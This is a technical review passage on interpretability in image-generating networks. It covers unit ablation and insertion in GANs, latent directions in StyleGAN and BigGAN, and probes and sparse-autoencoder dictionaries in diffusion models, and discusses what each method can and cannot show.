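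In a generator trained on outdoor churches, Bau and colleagues ablated increasingly large sets of tree units in layer 4, using the same sets for every image. As the sets grew, the trees became fewer and smaller, while the buildings remained. Sets chosen by the optimisation removed more of the trees than sets of the same size chosen by IoU, so the units that best match an object are not always the ones that contribute most to producing it.

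Selecting units by IoU still works fairly well. In 2020 Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees and measured the effect on 10,000 random church images. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. Walls and windows appeared where trees had stood, which they take as a sign that the generator computes more of the building than the finished picture shows. The later layers may instead have filled the gap using the remaining activity, without any hidden wall existing in advance. In either case, the other units at those positions carried enough information to draw a plausible building, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ablation simply damages part of the image.

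For conference rooms, Bau and colleagues found a separate set of 20 units for each of five object classes, then measured how many pixels each class lost over 1,000 random images when they ablated its units. Ablation removed most of the people, curtains and windows, but tables and chairs rarely disappeared and instead became smaller and sparser.

The same object can also be easy to remove in one generator and hard to remove in another. Bau and colleagues ablated 20 window units in generators trained on five scene categories, and this removed windows cleanly only in conference rooms. In bedrooms, windows were as hard to remove as tables and chairs are in conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or became fewer, and in others similar objects, such as paintings, replaced them. The pixel totals count a replacement by a painting as a successful removal because the segmentation model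 no longer detects a window there, although the generator still draws a framed rectangle on the wall.

### Why some objects resist removal

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is easier to remove if the generator has learned to produce the scene both with and without it. The generator has learned rooms with and without curtains, but it may have learned no conference room without chairs, because chairs define that kind of room. For bedrooms, they point to modern building codes, which require a window. A photograph of a bedroom may not show the window, though, so this part of the argument depends on how often windows appear in the training photographs.

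A competing explanation is that many units contribute redundantly to chairs. If 60 units do, ablating 20 leaves 40 active, so the chairs shrink without vanishing. This is plausible because dissection found 65 units that matched sofas in the living-room generator. The tree experiment also suggests redundancy, because ablating larger sets of units kept removing more trees.

Watermarks offer a useful test, since a generator plainly has a choice about them. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, studied a church generator of a later design, StyleGAN2, that sometimes copied the lettering of stock photographs. They marked the text in ten images, found the 60 units most correlated with it and counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images:

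| Change to the generator | Text in the middle | Text at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| One-direction change to a layer's weights | 0 | 0 |

After the loss of 60 units, some watermark text remained at the bottom of the images, and the rest of the picture had begun to change. Most of the images had no watermark to begin with, so a lack of alternatives to drawing the text cannot explain why it remained. The last row of the table describes an edit to one layer's weights that acts only along a single direction, a fixed mixture of the layer's inputs. This edit removed all the text and changed little else. The generator therefore had a compact way of controlling watermarks that a list of units described poorly, and the same could be true of chairs.

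A newer experiment on faces suggests that the effect of removing units also depends on what the model can generate instead. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, trained a small GAN with 1,987 filters (units, in the terms used here) on photographs of celebrities, and grouped the filters by the parts of the image they contributed to. Removing the group for brown hair produced blond people, and removing the group for blond hair produced brunettes. Removing the group for teeth turned open smiles into closed ones. When they removed the groups for eyes and teeth together, the mouth again closed, but a dark shape appeared where the eyes should have been.

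We expect a face to have eyes, roughly as we expect a conference room to have chairs, so the choice hypothesis predicts that the eyes will stay. Instead, they disappeared and the image broke down. Dixit and colleagues suggest that hair and smiles have natural alternatives but eyes do not. Their groups of units were not limited to 20 in one layer, which may be why the eyes disappeared when the chairs did not. This was a proof of concept on 32 generated faces, so it is suggestive at most.

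To measure each filter's contribution, Dixit and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. They remove the filters one after another in a random order, note how much the image changes when filter $i$ goes, and average over many orders:

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[V(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - V(S_i(R))\big]$$

$V(S)$ is the output of the network when only the filters in $S$ are intact, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of filters that come before $i$ in the ordering $R$. Suppose that either of two units can draw a complete window alone. Removing just one changes nothing, so a test of single units would score both at zero, while the Shapley value gives each one half. But two units that each draw half a window would also score one half. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot reveal redundancy, and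 that one has to study how units act in combination.

A generator may also be both unable to leave an object out and redundant in how it represents that object, if training devotes more units to objects that nearly every image needs. One could try to separate the two explanations by ablating increasingly large sets of units. If the chairs eventually vanish from an otherwise normal room, redundancy was the obstacle to removing them. If they vanish only when the rest of the room is badly degraded too, the generator probably can't produce that room without chairs. This second result would be hard to interpret, however, because removing many units damages an image anyway, so the test would need a control that ablates a random set of the same size.

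How easily an object can be removed is therefore a doubtful measure of how well a network represents it. Ablating a fixed number of units may remove less of an object that has many dedicated units than of one that has few.

### Adding doors to churches

Insertion tests whether activity in a few units is enough to make an object appear. Bau and colleagues took 20 door units in layer 4 of the church generator and set them, at a single position, to the values they typically take for doors. A door appeared if the position was on a building, and if a door was already there, it grew. Each new door had a size, orientation, material and style that suited its building, even though the forced values were always the same, so the other units must supply much of a door's appearance.

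The result depended heavily on the surroundings. Doors appeared most easily where there was already a window or brickwork, and could not be made to appear in trees or in the sky. Bau and colleagues confirmed this in 2020 on 10,000 images, choosing door units by IoU and testing them at every position of the grid.

To trace the effect of the insertion through the network, Bau and colleagues repeated it at a sample of positions and measured how much the units in each later layer changed, relative to their usual activity. The small change in layer 4 grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. In layer 14, the last before the network outputs the image's colours, the change was stronger for insertions near buildings than for those near trees or sky. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same research, describes this as a veto by the later layers.

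The measurements do not show a dedicated mechanism for suppressing the door, though the word "suppress" may suggest one. They average over all the units of a layer, so they show how far the signal travels but not which weights weaken it. Bau and colleagues list how the generator suppresses the door as an open question. One simple possibility is that the other 492 units at the position still have the values of sky, and the next layer's weighted sums favour sky.

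Inserting an object can also change other parts of the picture. Bau and colleagues describe an example in their paper on rewriting, where adding windows to a wall in a kitchen generator also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. A unit that produces windows can therefore change the pixels of tables, and someone who interprets the causal effect carelessly might conclude that the unit produces both objects.

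Dependence on context also affects comparisons between generators. The insertion half of the ACE is an average over random positions, so a generator whose images contain a lot of sky will score lower for doors than one whose images are mostly wall, even if their door units work equally well.

### Units that produce faults

Some units stand for no object at all. Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated each unit of layer 4 most strongly, and picked out 20 units whose images had visible faults. This took about ten minutes. They then ablated those units and compared the result with 50,000 photographs, using the FID, for which lower is better:

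| Images | FID | Raters who preferred the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.16 | |
| 20 fault units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random sets serve as a control. They show that the improvement comes from these particular units, and that a layer can lose 20 of its 512 units with no measurable harm. The 10,000 generated images were ones that strongly activated the fault units, so the figures describe the generator's bad images, not its average output. Bau and colleagues also report the same pattern with different numbers in their 2019 account, a fall from 52.87 to 32.11, compared with 52.27 for random units.

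Later work found the repair less complete. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021), Tousi, Jeong and colleagues labelled images from Progressive GANs by hand and judged 16.8 percent of the churches and 40.9 percent of the bedrooms to be faulty. They trained a classifier to recognise faulty images, used it to mark the regions responsible, and scored each unit by its overlap with those regions. Ablating the 20 highest-scoring units in layer 6 of the church generator removed some faults but left holes in walls and errors of texture. Several units contributed to each kind of fault, and the top 20 missed some of the texture units. Ablating 15 texture units picked by hand did remove the texture error.

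Adding more units to the set was no solution. A stain in one church image shrank as the set grew, but the trees and the building deteriorated with it, and the FID rose steeply. Tousi and colleagues instead turned units down, those with the highest fault scores the most, and did so in several successive layers. They compared the methods on 1,000 faulty images from each generator:

| Images | FID, churches | FID, bedrooms |
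|---|---|---|
| Faulty images, unaltered | 46.95 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst FID ablated | 40.66 | 48.48 |
| Units that overlap the faults ablated | 32.82 | 44.93 |
| Units turned down over several layers | 23.96 | 40.71 |
| Images without faults | 22.37 | 29.15 |

Here random ablation did make the images worse. A likely reason is that the sets were large, since Tousi and colleagues give 20 percent of the units as their standard setting, or about 100 in a layer of 512. Ablating a small set is thus fairly safe, but ablating the larger set that an object like a chair may require damages the image simply because so many units are removed. The success of the gentler method also suggests that many of these units are useful as well as producing faults. However, human raters still found faults in about half of the corrected images.

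### What a forced value can prove

If ablating a set of units removes the trees and leaves the rest of the image intact, the generator needed those units to draw those trees. If the trees stay, the units may still have contributed, because other units can compensate. If activating the units inserts trees, they are sufficient to produce trees given the other activity in that setting. None of these results explains how the later layers turn the activity into leaves and branches.

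The meaning of even a clear result depends on how the forced value affects the rest of the network. Ablation sets units to zero, but units in a Progressive GAN can also take negative values, so zero isn't their lowest value and may not be a common one. If a unit is normally well above zero everywhere, ablating it gives the later layers an input they never received in training, and an object might vanish because those layers are malfunctioning. The generator also rescales its activity after every convolution, so removing some units can strengthen the influence of the rest.

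Insertion raises the same concern. The constant $k$ is an average of real activity, which keeps each unit within its usual range. But in the 2020 experiment, Bau and colleagues raised all 20 door units to a level that each unit exceeds only 1 percent of the time. The generator may rarely or never produce that combination by itself.

In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) formalise this concern. They call an intervention faithful if the original generator could have produced each resulting image from some input. Forcing a unit to a large value may violate this condition, for instance by saturating neurons in later layers, and the result may be an artefact from which we learn little about how the generator normally works.

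Their alternative takes the new values from another image. They generate two images from random inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and record the activity of the chosen units $\mathcal{E}$ while the network produces the second image. They then run the first image again with those recorded values in place of its own. The average change at each pixel, over many pairs, is the influence of the units:

$$\mathrm{IM}(\mathcal{E}) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1, z_2}\,\big|\,Y_{v(z_2)}(z_1) - Y(z_1)\,\big|$$

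Besserve and colleagues made hybrid images by generating one image while giving some units the values they take in another. In one face model, they sorted the units by their influence on the image into three groups, which roughly controlled the background, the face and the hair. Swapping a group's values transferred that feature from one image to the other without visible seams. In a deeper face generator, they had to swap units in two successive layers before the effect became noticeable, so intervening on a single layer can understate what a group of units does.

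To test sofa units in this way, one could take their values from a room with no sofa at that position. Each unit would then have a value that the network actually produces, though its combination with the other units' values might still be new. Besserve and colleagues prove that swaps are faithful when the swapped units and the rest depend on separate parts of the random input. This proof does not apply to layer 4 of a Progressive GAN, because every unit there depends on the same 512 random input numbers.

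Requiring faithfulness can also be too strict. If a generator never draws a conference room without chairs, no faithful intervention can remove the chairs, even if a few units control them, because the generator could not have produced the resulting image. Finding those units requires pushing the generator outside its normal range. A convincing test then needs the other safeguards from these experiments, which are a comparison with random sets of the same number of units and a check that the rest of the room stays intact.

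## Finding objects that are spread over many units

Dissection can find an object only if a single unit is active roughly where the object is, but a generator could represent sofas with many units together. Suppose that each of a layer's 512 units is on average 0.2 standard deviations more active on sofas than elsewhere, that the units otherwise vary independently, and that half of all positions belong to sofas. The best cut-off on one unit then classifies 54 percent of positions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The sum of all 512 activities is 4.5 standard deviations higher on sofas than elsewhere, so a cut-off on the sum is right about 99 percent of the time. Dissection would label none of these units "sofa", even though the layer as a whole clearly distinguishes sofas from everything else.

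The weights that combine the units into such a signal form a direction in the space of the layer's activity. The church generator's watermarks seem to have depended on such a direction, since an edit along a single direction removed them completely and switching off 60 units did not. A layer may also have too few units for every object to have its own. Tinaz and colleagues start from the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents many more concepts than it has units. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and only a few of these directions are in use at a time.

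Researchers have mostly looked for directions in the random input of GANs. For diffusion models, they usually train a second network to break a layer's activity down into directions.

### Latent directions in scene GANs

A latent direction is a vector $n$ such that, for most random inputs $z$, moving from $z$ to $z + \lambda n$ changes one property of the image, such as the lighting. Every unit's activity depends on $z$, so a step along $n$ changes many units at once.

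Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, searched for such directions in StyleGANs, the successors of the Progressive GAN. They trained one generator on each of six scene categories, with training sets ranging from 126,000 images of churches to 1.3 million of living rooms, and used a published generator for bedrooms. To find the direction for "indoor lighting", they generated 500,000 images and scored each with an existing classifier that estimates how likely an image is to have indoor lighting. They kept the inputs that produced the 2,000 highest-scoring and the 2,000 lowest-scoring images. They then used a linear support vector machine to find the flat boundary that best separates these two groups of inputs. The direction $n$ is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to that boundary.

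This boundary is a probe, a classifier that researchers train on a network's internal vectors to predict a property they chose in advance. A probe can be accurate even if the generator has no control over the property. In the bedroom generator, the least accurate scene attribute probe, for "railroad", was still right 72.3 percent of the time. Bedrooms have no railroads, but the attribute classifier gives some bedrooms higher railroad scores than others, and the probe learns to predict these meaningless differences.

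Yang and colleagues therefore added a test by intervention. They took $K = 1{,}000$ new inputs, moved each one a fixed distance $\lambda = 2$ along the direction for property $i$, and measured how much the classifier's output $F_i$ rose:

$$\Delta s_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(F_i(G(z_k+\lambda n_i)) - F_i(G(z_k)),\; 0\big)$$

The score counts decreases as zero, so even a useless direction can have a positive score. If a step in that direction raises the output by 0.1 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half, the average change is zero but the score is 0.05. The score is therefore better for ranking properties than for deciding whether the generator controls a particular one.

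In the bedroom generator, the properties found in the most images were "no horizon", "man-made" and "enclosed area". Sorting by $\Delta s_i$ instead moved properties such as "wood" and "indoor lighting" to the top, along with less common ones such as "cluttered space". Properties that vary more score higher, and every bedroom is an enclosed area. The same would apply to objects. If every training photograph showed a bed, the generator might have no direction that adds or removes beds, and beds would score low even though the generator draws them constantly. The most common object could therefore come last in such a ranking, which matters for any comparison with the training data.

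### Which layers control layout, objects and attributes

StyleGAN converts $z$ into a second vector $w$ and, unlike the Progressive GAN, passes it to every layer $\ell$ through a learned linear map:

$$y^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}w + b^{(\ell)}$$

It is therefore possible to move $y^{(\ell)}$ in a few layers and leave the others alone. Yang and colleagues did this with a generator that they had trained on a mixture of bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms, and found that different properties responded in different layers. In a user study, 20 people also looked at images altered in different layers and chose the layers that best controlled each property:

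| Layers, of 14 | Property with the highest score | People who chose these layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layout of the room | 95% |
| 3–6 | Objects | 90% |
| 7–12 | Attributes, such as lighting and material | 85% |
| 13–14 | Colour scheme | 75% |

StyleGAN has two layers for each resolution, so layers 3 to 6 have grids of 8×8 and 16×16 positions. Bau and colleagues found the greatest variety of object units on the same two grids in the Progressive GAN. The two methods share very little but find objects at about the same depth, so it is less likely that either result comes from the method used.

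However, the study measured "objects" only indirectly, because the direction for this property separated types of room rather than, say, rooms with lamps from rooms without them. To track individual objects, Yang and colleagues generated 500 living rooms, moved them towards "bedroom" and then towards "dining room", and ran a segmentation model before and after each change. Most ceilings and floors stayed as they were, and some lamps stayed in the same place throughout. Sofas became beds and pillows, and the beds then became tables and chairs. The generator seems to use one part of its activity to represent that there is a large piece of furniture in a given place, and another part to represent which piece it is. A unit in the first part would be active on sofas in one image and on beds in another, but dissection would give it only one label.

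The effect of a direction also depends on which layers it is applied to. When Yang and colleagues applied the direction for indoor lighting to all the layers, the objects in the room changed too. When they applied it only to layers 7 to 12, the objects stayed. In the first two layers, every direction they tried changed only the layout, whatever property it was supposed to control. Some directions changed more than one property even in the right layers. For example, increasing the indoor lighting also changed the natural lighting.

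The attributes with high scores differed between scene categories. "Sunny" scored high for all the outdoor generators and "lighting" for all the indoor ones. The ten highest-scoring attributes included "boating" for bridges, "touring" for churches and towers, "reading" for living rooms, "eating" for kitchens and "socializing" for restaurants. This is one of the few comparisons between generators that differ mainly in their training photographs, and the results fit those photographs well. But it ranks attributes rather than objects, so a high score for "boating" may mean that the bridge generator can add water, boats or both, and the classifier's output doesn't show which. The results also couldn't include any property outside a fixed list of 102 attributes.

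### A vocabulary from people's descriptions

A search that starts from a list of properties can only find what is on the list. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) instead first chose directions without any property in mind, then showed people how each one changed the images and asked them to write down what they saw.

Their generator was a BigGAN, which receives a class vector $y$ along with the random input, so a single network can produce all 365 types of place in its training set. A random direction changes almost everything in the image at once and is hard to describe. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore looked for directions that leave the activity of one chosen layer nearly unchanged. If $G_\ell$ denotes the first $\ell$ layers, they used gradient descent to find

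$$d_{\ell} = \arg\min_{\lVert d\rVert = 1}\; \big\lVert G_\ell(z+d,\,y) - G_\ell(z,\,y)\big\rVert^2$$

They started with the last layer and worked backwards, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to those for later layers. This gave 20 directions for each of 64 random inputs, or 1,280 in all. For each direction, they generated four pairs of images, showing a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor market) before and after a step in that direction. Paid workers described the main change in each of the 5,120 pairs in one or two sentences.

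The descriptions usually mention several changes at once, such as snow, a darker sky and a colder look. To separate them, Schwettmann and colleagues assumed that a direction is roughly the sum of one direction per word. Let $D$ be a table with one annotated direction per row, and $W$ a table of zeros and ones that records which words appear in each description. They then solved for the table $E$ of word directions:

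$$E = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^\top D$$

This is a linear regression with a penalty, $\lambda = 100$, that keeps the word directions short. If one description contains "snow" and "cold" and another contains "snow" and "tree", the regression tends to assign the part that the two descriptions' directions share to "snow".

Workers used 2,800 different terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once and 122 appeared for all four types of place. Schwettmann and colleagues sorted the terms that occurred at least five times for a given place into three groups:

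| | Cottage | Kitchen | Lake | Medina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 35% | 29% | 24% | 25% |
| Attributes, including colour | 48% | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| Geometry, such as size and position | 17% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Number of terms | 178 | 140 | 184 | 139 |

Attributes outnumber objects in all four types of place, and half of the attributes concern colour or light. By these figures, there are about 62 object terms for cottages, 44 for lakes, 41 for kitchens and 35 for medinas. These counts do not show that the network represents more objects for cottages than for kitchens. The percentages count different words, not how often people used them, and a colour change is easy to notice in any picture. The researchers also removed common words for the setting itself, such as "house" and "lake", before counting. Most importantly, one network produced all four types of place, so the differences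 do not come from separate training on each.

A second experiment tested whether each word's direction produces the change the word describes. Participants saw a word, an image and four altered versions of the image, and had to pick the version made with that word's direction. They were right 66 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for guessing. For the 20 most frequent terms for each place, accuracy averaged 79 percent for attributes, 64 percent for objects and 47 percent for geometry. Accuracy varied widely between objects. In kitchens, people recognised added windows 87 percent of the time and cabinets 60 percent, but tables and walls only 13 percent, which is below chance. "Table" was among the 20 terms people used most often, but the regression did not find a single direction that reliably adds a table. Tables may vary too much for one direction to cover them, or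 they may appear in the descriptions only as a side effect of other changes. Counting object words therefore overestimates how many objects have a usable direction.

Word directions also carried over between types of place to some extent. Participants' accuracy fell to 39 percent when directions from one type of place were applied to another. Yet the researchers could add snow to a medina, although no training photograph of a medina showed any. A generator trained only on medinas could hardly have done this, so the result shows that training on one category can affect the images a shared network generates for another.

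Schwettmann and colleagues made one comparison between training sets. It covered lakes, the only type of place in both ImageNet and Places, the collection of scene photographs used to train their main generator. The same number of directions produced less than 75 percent as many different terms for lakes in a BigGAN trained on ImageNet as in the generator trained on Places. They suggest that ImageNet may have fewer and less varied photographs of lakes. The number of different words also depends on how the directions are chosen. In a separate comparison with 6,000 descriptions of each kind, their layer-based directions produced 3,156 different words, those from an earlier method called GANSpace 2,975, and random ones 2,316. Vocabulary sizes can therefore be compared between generators only if the directions are chosen in the same way and the number of descriptions is the same.

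Latent directions are of limited use for locating objects because they apply to the whole image. A direction for windows adds them wherever the generator places windows. To find where in the picture a network represents an object, researchers need to look at the activity in its layers.

### Probing a diffusion model's layers

A diffusion model accepts an image as input, which makes its layers easy to probe. Researchers can add noise to a photograph, run the network for one step, and train a classifier on the activity in a layer. Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024), in *Revelio*, did this with several models, mostly using an empty prompt so that no text revealed what the photograph showed. One of their tests used photographs of pets and asked for the breed:

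| Model and layer | Accuracy with little noise ($t=25$) | Accuracy with more noise ($t=200$) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, middle of the U-Net | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, second decoder block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, middle of the U-Net | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, second decoder block | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| DeepFloyd-IF, middle of the U-Net | 61.2% | 54.1% |
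| DeepFloyd-IF, second decoder block | 84.1% | 76.1% |
| DiT, a diffusion transformer, block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

On this noise scale, $t = 0$ is a clean image and $t = 1{,}000$ is pure noise. In all three U-Nets, the middle of the network was much less informative about breeds than a later block. This would make sense if the shortcut connections carry fine detail around the middle. DeepFloyd-IF denoises the pixels themselves, while Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image. Kim and colleagues think this may be why noise reduced DeepFloyd-IF's accuracy more.

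The lesson of the railroad probe also applies to this classifier, which had four convolutional layers and 40 million parameters of its own, so it could combine scattered clues in a way that the diffusion model never does. Its accuracy shows how much information about breeds is available in a layer, but not whether the diffusion model uses that information to draw a particular breed. A probe also needs labelled examples of every class, so it can test whether a network represents stoves but cannot list what the network represents.

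### Learning a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder addresses the second problem, because it finds features without labels. The researcher chooses a layer and a denoising step, generates many images, and stores the vector $r$ of all unit activities at each position. The autoencoder turns $r$ into a longer vector $g$, in which almost all entries are zero, and then tries to recover $r$ from it:

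$$g = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(r-b))\big) \qquad \hat r = b + \sum_i g_i\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Training adjusts the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the offset $b$ and the dictionary directions $d_i$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert r - \hat r\rVert^2$. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty $\lambda\lVert g\rVert_1$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in $g$ and pushes small entries to zero.

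Without the limit on active entries, countless sets of directions would reproduce the activity equally well, and there would be no reason to prefer one. If at most 20 entries may be active at a position, a direction that stands for "sofa" is a good way to save entries wherever there is a sofa. Each entry $g_i$ has a value at every position, so it has a feature map like a unit's, and researchers can name it by its overlap with an object's mask. They can then add $d_i$ to the activity or subtract it to see whether the object appears or disappears.

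Tinaz and colleagues followed this procedure with Stable Diffusion v1.4. They recorded activity for 200,000 prompts at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps, in three blocks in and around the middle of the U-Net. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of block and step, using a dictionary of 5,120 directions to represent the 1,280 activities at each position. With 20 active entries and the prompt present, the reconstructions explained 45 to 65 percent of the variance in the activity. The unexplained share is large enough that the dictionary could be missing some objects.

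### When objects appear during denoising

Once the features had names, Tinaz and colleagues used them to predict where each object in a prompt would end up. At each position, they averaged numerical representations of the words in the strongest features' labels, and marked the position if this average was close to the representation of the object's word. On 5,000 new prompts, features from the middle of the U-Net at the first step predicted the objects' final areas with a mean IoU of about 0.26, even though the model's own estimate of the finished picture showed nothing recognisable at that point. The accuracy had mostly stopped rising by the middle step.

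An IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge on its own, because a guess that puts every object in the middle of the picture would also overlap with many of them. The prompt had already specified which objects to draw, so mainly their positions emerged. However, a rough layout was also detectable when the network ran without the prompt. At the first step this run receives only noise, so the noise probably determines part of the layout. If so, the starting noise could also partly determine the layout in a scene generator that takes no prompt.

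The features became more specific at later steps. In one picture of a church, the region that matched the word "church" covered the whole building at the middle step but left out the doors and windows at the last step, apparently because these now had their own features. Across the dictionary, the objects listed under each feature became more similar in meaning, and the features became more distinct from one another. The same model, trained on the same data, could therefore have a higher count of door features at the last step than at the middle one.

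Interventions gave clearer evidence than the predictions. For ten kinds of object, such as dogs and doors, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine the object to one quarter of the picture. They added multiples of the object's directions inside that quarter and subtracted the directions elsewhere, and then used a segmentation model to find the object's centre. They also tried to change the style of 1,000 images, for example to that of a cartoon, and counted a success if the image became more similar to the words for that style:

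| Step of the intervention | Object in the intended quarter | Style moved towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Last | 23% | 78% |

By chance, 25 percent of the objects would be in the intended quarter. For style, any rise in similarity counted as a success, so a random change might succeed about half of the time. Early features thus control where objects go, and by the middle of the process it is too late to move them. At the last step, the features track the objects very accurately but can no longer move them, another case in which a feature matches an object without determining its position. The early interventions needed a multiplier of 4,000, however, compared with 400 in the middle, which Tinaz and colleagues attribute to information that bypasses the altered block through the shortcut connections.

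Separate dictionaries for each step also don't link a bed feature at the first step to a bed feature at the last, so counting both would count one representation twice. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single dictionary on the whole sequence of activities at each position, using six of the 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

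The difficulty is that activity changes slowly, so a dictionary trained on the raw sequence uses most of its capacity on content that merely persists. Yeung and colleagues therefore fitted a linear prediction of each activity from the one before and kept only what the prediction missed:

$$e_i = r_i - (W_i\, r_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The autoencoder receives the first activity $r_0$ and the five leftovers $e_1$ to $e_5$. If a bed appears at the third of these steps and then stays, it is visible in $e_2$ and mostly absent from the later leftovers, so one feature at one step can describe it.

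Yeung and colleagues compared this with an autoencoder trained on the raw sequence, giving both 3,840 features and about 50 active ones per position. The new version explained more of the variance in the leftovers (31 percent, compared with 18 percent) but less of the variance in the raw activity (47 percent, compared with 58 percent). It is therefore better for finding when something enters the picture, but worse as a complete description of what a layer contains. For 59 percent of its features, at least three-fifths of the change over time happened between two neighbouring steps, compared with 37 percent for the other version. The researchers also switched the prompt partway through generation, and could identify when the switch had happened from the few features that changed most.

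### How the choice of images and method affects the features

A dictionary describes the activity on which it was trained, and that activity depends on the images. Besides their probes, Kim and colleagues trained autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5's activity for three collections of photographs. They averaged the activity over all positions, so a feature had one value per photograph. To measure how closely the features followed the collection's own classes, they took the ten photographs that activated each feature most and calculated the standard deviation of their class numbers. Lower values mean that a feature's photographs tend to share a class:

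| Layer of the U-Net | Pets | Caltech-101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 9.48 | 9.35 | 25.35 |
| First decoder block | 9.90 | 15.65 | 29.10 |
| Second decoder block | 8.59 | 21.33 | 34.3 |
| Third decoder block | 9.67 | 25.61 | 36.38 |

The figures are comparable only within a column, since the collections have different numbers of classes. The measure is also crude, because it treats classes 1 and 2 as more alike than classes 1 and 30. Even so, the best layer differs between the first two columns. For pets, the second decoder block did best and its features picked out breeds, while features in the middle layer grouped animals by their position in the picture. For Caltech-101, which contains very different things such as sailing ships and elephants, the middle layer did best by far. Features in the second decoder block grouped these photographs by qualities such as a white background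 or a sketch-like look. Kim and colleagues suggest that coarse shape is enough to tell ships from elephants but not one breed of dog from another.

The best denoising step also changed, from $t = 25$ for pets to $t = 200$ for Caltech-101. The network was the same in every case, so these differences come from the photographs used to examine it. This makes it harder to compare a kitchen generator with a church generator. If each one's dictionary comes from its own images, a difference between the dictionaries may reflect those images as well as the networks.

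The method can even change the balance between the objects and attributes found. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of dictionary on FLUX.1 Schnell, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters, mainly at a layer about halfway through the model. One dictionary came from a sparse autoencoder. The other, called ITDA, uses activity vectors copied from the data instead of trained directions, and adds a new vector whenever the existing ones reconstruct it poorly.

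A language model described each feature from the images that activated it most, then tried to identify the feature's images from that description. By this test, the autoencoder and ITDA dictionaries were about equally interpretable, and both did better than the image model's individual neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely high. When Shabalin and colleagues inspected the features, they found that the autoencoder's tended to represent concrete objects, such as hats and faces, while ITDA's tended to represent colours, textures and regions. The same layer would therefore appear to contain mostly objects or mostly attributes, depending on the dictionary, and this difference would not show up in the interpretability score.

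How the data was prepared had an even larger effect on the number of features. In FLUX.1, a few dozen directions account for most of the variance in activity. With an ordinary autoencoder, more than 99 percent of the dictionary entries were dead (almost never active), leaving fewer than 1,000 in use. After Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activity so that every direction had the same variance, fewer than 30 percent were dead. Objects whose signals lie in the weaker directions could easily be missing from the first dictionary but present in the second.

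Adding a feature to the model's activity often produced what the feature's label suggested, but only if the prompt was already related to the label. A feature for anime style worked with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person". Similarly, door units in the church generator could add a door to a wall but not to the sky. A failed insertion therefore does not prove that the feature's label is wrong.

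### How many features one object has

Evidence from faces suggests that the number of features per object depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, which makes that number a less reliable basis for ranking objects. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of increasing size on the middle layer of a diffusion model for faces. Enlarging the dictionary from 8,192 to 262,144 entries reduced the reconstruction error from 0.093 to 0.006. The share of entries with an average activity above a fixed threshold fell from 6.3 to 0.39 percent, but the number of such entries rose from about 520 to about 1,020. A bigger dictionary may split one feature for "table" into several for kinds of table, which would raise that object's rank without any change in the generator.

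Training an autoencoder also starts from random numbers, so a second run on the same activity may produce a different dictionary, and one run isn't enough to tell which features would reappear. Counting an object's features over several runs would give a range, and a difference between two objects would need to be larger than that range to be meaningful.

He and colleagues start from a named property, such as "smiling", instead of searching through unnamed features. They train a linear map that turns the dictionary entries into a change in activity, adjusting it until the altered picture has moved towards the target word, as measured by an image and text model called CLIP. The entries with the largest weights in the map are the ones that belong to the property. In a dictionary of 65,536 entries, a probe that used only the top entry recognised smiling faces 67 percent of the time, compared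 with 50 percent for guessing. With the top 16 entries, it reached 99 percent. For "big nose", the same increase raised accuracy only from 68 to 82 percent. A property can therefore remain spread over many sparse features even after the autoencoder has separated the activity into them.

Editing gave the opposite result. He and colleagues divided the change in the target property by the average change in other properties. When they altered only the top entry, this ratio stayed stable even for strong edits. Altering more entries at once lowered the ratio because the other entries also affected the rest of the face. The best number of features for detecting a property therefore differs from the best number for changing it without affecting others, and anyone ranking properties by number of features has to specify which of the two they are using.

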